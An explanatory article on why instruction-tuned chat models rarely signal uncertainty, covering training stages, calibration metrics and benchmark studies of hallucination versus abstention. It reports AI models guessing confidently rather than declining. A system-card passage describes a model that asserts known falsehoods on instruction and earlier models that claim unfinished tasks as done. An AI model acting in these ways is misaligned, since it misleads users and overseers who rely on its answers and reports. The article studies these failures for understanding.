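# Why instruction-tuned language models often fail to signal their own limitations to users

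## What it means for a model to signal a limitation

A limitation signal is anything in a chat assistant's answer that indicates to the user that the answer is less likely to be right, such as "I don't know", "probably" or a stated percentage. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are built on large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a vast body of writing. Companies train these models further to follow instructions. The resulting assistants answer most questions fluently, including many that they lack the knowledge or ability to answer well. A careful human adviser would usually admit this, but an assistant often gives a specific, confident answer with little in the text to show that it may be wrong.

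In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month only "if you know". In three separate attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The required format didn't let the model express uncertainty about a date, but "if you know" allowed it to decline. A user who asked only once would have had no way to tell from the answer that the model was guessing. A model can also fail to signal a limit in its abilities. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again only if the model knew, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the correct answer is 1.

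### How developers build a chat assistant

An assistant goes through several stages of training, each with its own target. Most companies keep their training data private, so the numbers below come from Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models.

The first and largest stage is text prediction, or pretraining. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge corpus, given the tokens before it, by maximising the sum of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and two shorter continuations of it took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but, as *Modularized Reinforcement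 Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, is not guaranteed to follow instructions. It may well continue a question with another question.

Developers next collect prompts paired with good responses and continue training the model on them with the same prediction objective. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage shapes how the model responds but adds little raw capability. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering, was trained on about 2.3 million examples, most with answers written by other language models.

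In the classic form of preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, a reward model learns to imitate those judgements, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, bypasses the reward model. Olmo 3 Think was trained on 200,000 such pairs. Its developers treated a large model's answer as the better one and the answer from a much smaller model of the same family as the worse one, without comparing the answers one by one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, covers both training on example answers and preference training.

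The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which produces what developers call reasoning models. The model makes several long attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" would earn the same 0 as a wrong answer. This stage used about 100,000 prompts, which also covered code, instruction following and general chat, where a language model often did the grading.

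None of these objectives contains a term for admitting doubt. Developers can add one only deliberately, for instance by including example answers that decline or by giving credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that text prediction makes some falsehoods statistically unavoidable and that right-or-wrong grading then causes models to keep guessing.

### Kinds of response and kinds of signal

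*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis built around the four possible outcomes of asking a model a factual question. The model gets 6,000 difficult questions, no search tools, and an instruction to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

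| Response | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains or is equivalent to the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning | 28.0 |
| Abstaining | Gives no answer | "I'm not certain of the exact value…" |

Jackson and colleagues use these counts to compute a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate is $i/(i+p+a)$, where $i$ is the number of wrong responses, $p$ the number of partly correct responses and $a$ the number of abstentions. A model that answers few questions correctly can therefore still have a low rate if it abstains often.

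The four classes leave out most of what a user would want to know about doubt. A wrong answer phrased as "I think it's 28.0" is just as wrong as a flat "28.0", but it signals doubt to the user. Abstention is the clearest signal, but it leaves the user without an answer. A hedge gives the answer less forcefully. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes an example that combines the two: "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". A stated probability ("I am 80% sure") is easier to test than a hedge because a researcher can compare the number with the share of answers that turn out right.

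A clarifying question is appropriate when the problem lies partly in the request. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. A reliable human assistant would admit ignorance or ask for more context, but each of the three invented a different expansion. ChatGPT's reply opened with a caution that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The caution applied to the acronym in general, not to the invented phrase. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is true but even less specific, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike.

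Some evidence of a model's uncertainty never appears in its text, which is all the user sees. A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, which researchers often adjust for length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this computed confidence from the confidence a model puts into words and from behaviour such as hedging or declining. The three can differ. For example, a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

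### Abstention and policy refusal

An assistant may also decline because the request is not allowed. The reply can look much like an abstention ("I can't help with that"), but users can't learn from it what the model could have answered. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by the reason for declining. A model makes a safety refusal when a request is harmful or disallowed, even though it may be capable of fulfilling it, and abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Developers also teach the two behaviours at different stages and from different data, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

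von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals in public training data along the same line. Their "cannot" group covers missing channels (a text-only model asked for a picture), missing skills, invalid premises and missing information. Missing information includes events after the training data ends, facts that nobody knows, facts absent from the training data, and context that the user left out. The birthday is most likely a fact absent from the data, and the Ds in DEEPSEEK are a matter of skill. The groups can overlap. If a user asks a text-only model for an explicit image, it both cannot and should not comply.

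Usage in the literature is looser than this. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm, and extend it to expressions of uncertainty. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) limits the term to queries that a model cannot reliably resolve, which is close to the sense used here. When a benchmark counts refusals on grounds of harm together with refusals due to inability, a model's refusal of dangerous requests can be mistaken for recognition of its own limits.

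### Calibration and discrimination

When a model states its confidence as a probability, that confidence can be tested exactly. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard analogy of a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

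The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

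$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is the best result on both. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Model A's stated confidence is 90% on some answers and 60% on others, while Model B's is 70% on all ten.

| Answer | Outcome | A's confidence | A's squared error | B's confidence | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
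| 1 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 7 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
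| Total | 7 right | | 1.45 | | 2.10 |

Model A has two bins of five answers. In the 90% bin all five are right, a gap of 0.1. In the 60% bin two of five are right, a gap of 0.2. Its ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and its Brier score is 1.45 / 10 = 0.145. Model B has one bin, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is exactly 0. Its Brier score is 2.10 / 10 = 0.21. (Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement.)

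Model B is perfect by the first measure, but its statements don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A user of Model A can catch all three errors by checking only the five 60% answers, while a user of Model B has no reason to check any one answer before another. The Brier score reflects some of this difference. ECE reflects none of it because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

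Researchers measure discrimination directly with AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.86 and Model B scores 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures rank, so if every Model A figure were 30 points lower, its AUROC would stay at 0.86 while its ECE rose to 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems fair for someone who needs the number itself, but discrimination is harder to do without when the aim is to warn a user. A developer can correct Model A's figures by relabelling them afterwards, but no relabelling of Model B's constant 70% will separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

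Developers rarely publish measurements of either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. The report on the older GPT-4 had included some calibration figures.

### What a useful signal has to do

The same reasoning applies to signals without numbers. A hedge is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its hedged answers are wrong 72% of the time and its unhedged answers 16%, so the hedge is worth heeding. More hedging is not an improvement in itself. If the model hedged on 60% of all its answers, right or wrong, a hedged answer would be wrong 30% of the time, the same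 as any other.

The signal also has to reach the user. Token probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, but someone who reads only the finished text doesn't see them. Even a stated percentage can be a poor signal, because it depends both on the model's internal estimate of what it knows and on how accurately the wording conveys that estimate.

Finally, the user has to understand the signal. According to studies cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. The tone of an answer therefore works as a signal even when nobody intended it to. A reader who takes unhedged prose for certainty is in effect reading "100%" beside each of the ten answers in the table. That gives an ECE and a Brier score of 0.30 each, both worse than either model's.

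## How often models answer wrongly instead of declining

A confident tone would mislead few users if assistants declined whenever they lacked an answer, but they seldom do. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, September 2024) showed this by comparing 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project of the BigScience research collaboration. Seventeen were base models and fifteen had some form of instruction tuning. The tuned models gave more right answers than the base models but also more wrong ones, because they left far fewer questions unanswered.

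### How the study worked

The researchers chose five kinds of task that differ in how much they depend on knowledge, calculation or handling of text.

| Domain | Task | Items | What makes an item harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Anagram | Unscramble 3 to 20 letters into a word | 1,570 | More letters |
| Locality | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | A less well-known starting city |
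| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit supplied information | 730 | Longer texts and larger changes |

The models received every item in 15 wordings that a person might naturally use and produced about 4.2 million responses. Simple rules sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response is avoidant if it doesn't attempt the question, whatever the reason.

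Models should decline more often as questions get harder, so the researchers needed a scale of difficulty to check whether they do. They based it on a first human study, in which participants judged how hard the items were and tried to solve some of them. For most domains, the researchers took the countable feature that best matched people's expectations of difficulty and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people expected to fail. On this scale, the three-letter anagram "efe" scores 18 and a 16-letter scramble of "acknowledgements" scores 97.

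The study's central measure is the share of wrong answers among all answers that aren't correct:

$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

Here $i$ is the number of incorrect answers and $a$ the number of avoidant ones. Zhou and colleagues call a high value "ultracrepidarianism", from an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. The ratio covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it can rise even when a model gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 40 wrong. Its ratio is 50%. If its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong, the ratio rises to 88%.

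### Fewer avoided questions, more wrong answers

In the actual data, tuned models did worse than base models on both figures, with a markedly higher share of incorrect answers and a markedly higher ratio. Within the GPT series, avoidance fell drastically between GPT-3 ada, the smallest model, and text-davinci-003, a version tuned on human preferences. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed the same change, but less strongly.

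Tuning reduces avoidance because a base model may continue a question with any plausible text, while a tuned model has learned to follow it with an answer. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that developers contribute by aiming for higher benchmark scores and for assistants that look diligent because they always offer something meaningful. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because among base models alone, the larger ones gave considerably more wrong answers than the smaller ones. Size by itself seems to make a model better at producing text that looks like an answer, and such text is often wrong.

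Avoidance also did not track difficulty. Errors became more frequent on harder items, but in most cases avoidance either stayed flat or rose at first and then levelled off. It correlated with difficulty only weakly and for a few models and tasks, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. One possible explanation is that much of the avoidance had nothing to do with how well the model understood the question. Whether a base model produces unrelated text instead of an answer probably depends more on the prompt's wording than on how many digits the sum has. A tuned model that has learned to answer everything would answer the hard questions too.

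Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct in any domain, once the researchers discounted lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Users therefore couldn't rely on the models to answer easy questions correctly or to decline very difficult ones.

A second human study tested whether people catch these errors when they check. Participants marked model outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer as correct, and participants made it rarely enough for safe use only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check the result quickly. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist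 would presumably catch more errors in chemistry, so the result applies to the general public rather than to specialists checking work in their own field.

### How much of the avoidance was restraint

The fall in avoidance from base to tuned models overstates any drop in how often models signal their limits. Zhou and colleagues count three things as avoidance: statements that the model can't answer, refusals on ethical grounds, and output that nobody could read as an answer. The base models' avoidance tended to be of the third kind, such as stray text from a small model given a long anagram.

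Some tuned models gained a little. The researchers looked at the types of avoidance and found that explanations that the model didn't know or couldn't do what the user had asked, which are proper abstentions, had replaced some of the unusable text. They call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent across models and too small to offset the general drop.

There is still some reason to count garbled output. A person who asks for a sum and gets a string of unrelated exercises can see at once that the model has failed, unlike a person who gets a neat but wrong 12-digit total. The finding holds up well if it is narrowed to the claim that tuning replaced many failures users would notice with failures they often miss, but it isn't evidence that base models had a better sense of their limits.

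The set-up may also have discouraged abstention. The researchers used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation), and some of their prompts asked for only the requested output. A model might decline more readily if told that declining was acceptable. The models tested are also old now, and the study left out reasoning models and systems that can use tools. In notes to their published code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, the researchers add that the lack of prudent avoidance persists in three later models from 2024, which are OpenAI's o1 (a reasoning model), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

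### A test that invites models to decline

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, explicitly permits models to decline. Its prompt asks for just the answer, without explanation, and asks the model to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This is milder than the instruction Jackson and colleagues describe, which is to answer only if confident. The prompt doesn't set a confidence threshold or mention how the firm will score the reply, so it leaves unclear whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

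Because the prompt asks for a bare answer, it also leaves little room for hedges, so a model must more or less choose between a flat statement and an abstention. The grading, done by another language model, is lenient toward replies that fall in between. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, then offers two names, one of them correct, and the reply counts as an abstention.

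The main score at launch was the Omniscience Index, which the firm now calls the net score. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, it is

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or a partly correct answer scores zero. If a model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right and would otherwise be wrong, answering changes the score by $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever $q$ is above 50%. That threshold is lenient for a question about a drug dose, though perhaps reasonable for low-stakes trivia. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

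The index depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The hallucination rate, $i/(i+p+a)$, measures only the second. It is nearly the same as Zhou and colleagues' ratio, except that its denominator also includes partly correct answers.

When the index launched in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, out of 36 models. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. All but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions, but none got more than 39% right. The table shows four of the models, with all figures except the index in per cent. The shares of wrong answers and of partly correct or declined answers, Opus's hallucination rate and the last three index values are calculated from the published scores.

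| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions per hundred. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered less than half as many correctly as either, but was far more likely to decline when it could not answer correctly. Its index is still below zero because it gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

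Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, this mainly reflected its accuracy, which was 14 points above that of Grok 4. An accuracy of about 53% and an index of 13 imply that the model answered some 40% of all questions wrongly, or more than four-fifths of those it failed to get right, and hardly ever declined.

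These rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant errs in everyday use. Artificial Analysis had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Typical users ask easier questions and often have web search turned on. The rates are better evidence of what models do when they lack the knowledge to answer. Even for that purpose, Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of models to question sets of a different difficulty.

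The launch data also confirm part of what Zhou and colleagues found. Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't have consistently lower hallucination rates. Greater knowledge leaves a model fewer questions to get wrong, but it doesn't seem to teach the model to decline the questions it can't answer.

### The current scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The new version drops questions that models had come to answer too easily, so most models score lower on it. Scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable, but the best accuracy rose from 39% to 79% even though the new set should be harder.

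The 79% belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, run at its maximum effort setting, which also leads on the net score with 67. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives both figures, and together they reveal how the model handles questions that it can't answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the wrong answers come to 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions. The model failed to answer 100 − 79 = 21% correctly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 12 out of every 21 questions it missed:

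$$\frac{79-67}{100-79}=\frac{12}{21}\approx 57\%$$

Both published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the result could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for the next two entries in the ranking, which are both Fable 5.2 at lower effort settings. Within that margin, the effort setting makes no visible difference.

Of the questions to which Fable 5.2 gave a right or a wrong answer, it got about 13% wrong (12 out of 91), compared with 56% for GPT-5 a year earlier. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 a hard factual question is therefore much less likely to get a false answer. But when Fable 5.2 lacks the answer, it is still more likely to give a wrong one than to admit that it doesn't know, and it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. The same figure for Claude 4.1 Opus, which was less than half as accurate, was 49%. The two models faced different questions, but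 there is no sign here that models have become more likely to decline when they lack the answer as they have become more accurate.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a strong model, has a hallucination rate of 4% at its medium setting. This is the lowest rate in the table, matched by Gemini 4 Argon after rounding. Carbon's accuracy can't be above roughly 66%, because a higher accuracy combined with such a low hallucination rate would lift its net score above the third-placed entry's 64. It must therefore have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

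| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | at most about 66% |
| Wrong | about 12% | at most about 4% |
| Partly right or declined | about 9% | about a third or more |

The better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, for illustration, that Carbon gets 50% of the questions right. At a hallucination rate of 4%, it then gets 2% wrong. Fable gives 29 more right answers per hundred questions and 10 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does the user more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for a lawyer checking citations, but it probably isn't for a student who wants leads to follow up.

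### Why the most accurate model may be poor at declining

Accuracy depends on how many facts a model can recall, while the hallucination rate depends on whether it guesses or declines when it can't recall one. Guessing raises accuracy slightly, so a ranking by accuracy alone can place a model that guesses above one that declines. For example, two models might both recall the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If the first always guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average, for a net score of 28 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If the second declines all 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong, for a net score of 60 and a hallucination rate of 0%.

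Real models are less extreme, but the two rankings have continued to differ. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ranked first on accuracy and 15th on avoiding wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate in the current table, at 8%. Because accuracy closely follows size, it probably answers relatively few of the questions correctly.

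A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good, and neither does high accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes both in the firm's Intelligence Index as separate components, with accuracy counting for 10% of the total and the absence of hallucination for 5%. A developer who tracked only the net score could reach the same number by adding knowledge or by reducing guesses, but users would notice the difference.

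A newer model may decline less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The test used Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. That was slightly lower than Mythos 5's score, though within the margin of error, and higher than every other Claude model's.

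Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, but its score barely changed because the two increases roughly cancelled out. This is neutral under the test's scoring, but less so for users, who can't tell which of the new answers are wrong. Mythos 5.1 more often answers questions that Mythos 5 would have declined, and it presents right and wrong answers in the same form.

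Anthropic's other honesty tests of Mythos 5.1 had mixed results. The model was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and it judged the claims to be fairly harmless. In simulated conversations, however, it was less likely than earlier models to invent the contents of files or messages it had supposedly received, or to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Admitting ignorance of a fact seems to be a separate habit from reporting accurately on material in the conversation, so a model that improves at such reporting won't necessarily admit ignorance more often.

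### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a single correct answer, so a model that declines has failed to recall it. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets that contain such questions. Some of these questions concern things that nobody knows, while others rest on a false premise, ask for a verdict on a matter of opinion, or depend on outdated information.

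The collection also covers underspecified questions, which leave out information needed to answer them. For example, a user might ask when a train will arrive if it leaves at nine o'clock and travels at 80 kilometres an hour, without giving the distance. The right response is to point out that the distance is missing or ask for it. A model that makes up a distance may do the arithmetic correctly and still give a worthless answer, and a hurried reader could easily miss the invented figure.

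Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, which fits the results on factual recall. They also found, less expectedly, that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. A careful system prompt raised the rate of abstention, but the researchers don't believe it fixed the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

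One plausible explanation is that the problems used for this kind of training nearly always have a solution. Training on thousands of them rewards a model for continuing until it produces a number, and includes few cases where the correct response is that there isn't enough information. The comparison can't show whether long reasoning itself or the choice of training problems causes the harm.

The current AA-Omniscience scores indirectly support the second possibility. Gemini 4 Argon reached its hallucination rate of 4% at a high effort setting, so a model can evidently reason at length and still decline when it doesn't know a fact. However, recognising that it doesn't know a fact is a different task from recognising that a question is missing information, and a developer could train a model to do the first without improving the second.

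## What a model registers internally about its own knowledge

When a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, it may have no internal information that separates the question from ones it can answer, or it may have that information but fail to convey it. Developers would have to create a missing signal, but would only have to connect an existing one to the model's words. Experiments since 2022 suggest that the information is present for many factual errors, especially those about obscure subjects, but missing for errors that a model produces in much the same way as its correct answers.

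### Probabilities of answer options

The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to give it a question with lettered options and look up the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests.

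For open questions, the researchers used a measure called P(True). After the model wrote an answer, they put that answer into a new prompt, asked the model whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". When the prompt included worked examples, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Without examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50%, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

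The probability a model gives an option only measures how that option compares with the others. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply because the model rarely chose it. A model can evidently rank four answers well and still be poor at rejecting all of them.

Newer models do act on this kind of confidence when they can decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. The probability it assigned to its chosen option, rescaled because the raw figures were too extreme, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. When the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its confidence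 in the first round predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

However, GPT-4o used only part of the available information. It got 69.1% of the questions it did not decline right, about five points more than before. If it had kept its first answers and declined the same number of questions, starting with those where its confidence was lowest, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that at least 81% of the remaining answers would have been right. The prompt may account for some of the difference, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. Models also differ in how readily they decline questions, and Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of them.

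### Agreement among repeated samples

Option probabilities don't carry over easily to free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The procedure has three steps:

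1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Have a language model group together the answers that imply each other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the simpler of the two versions, with $n_k$ answers in group $k$ and $N$ answers in total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

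Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. It can raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers from a model asked for the launch date of a television service.

Sampling ten answers to see how much they vary takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, but a model's internal state contains some of this information. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a simple classifier can use that state to estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers would differ in meaning, even when the model generates only one.

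### Probes trained on internal activations

Such a classifier, called a probe, reads a model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer on the way from the prompt to the next token. To build one, researchers have the model answer a large set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the question. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

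$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

predicts whether the answer is right, and test the result on new questions. The model itself stays unchanged.

Kadavath and colleagues built an early predictor called P(IK), for "probability that I know". They added a small output unit to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how many of the model's 30 sampled answers would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. But the training adjusted the whole model, so the result shows what a model can learn about its own knowledge, which may be more than it registered beforehand.

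Later work also found a signal without modifying the models. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) probed models of 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had processed a question but before they had produced a token. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

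In mathematics, the signal depends on how long the model reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 87% to 92%, but lowered the AUROC of a probe read before the reasoning began from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success increasingly depends on steps the model has yet to write. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some information remained. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.68 at low effort, so part of what a probe detects is the type of question.

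In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, and better still when they read the activations after the model had worked out a solution. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance, and calls this a "readout failure".

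Models can also hold right answers that they don't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They then compared how often a probe and the model's own output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe did 40% better on average across three open models (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

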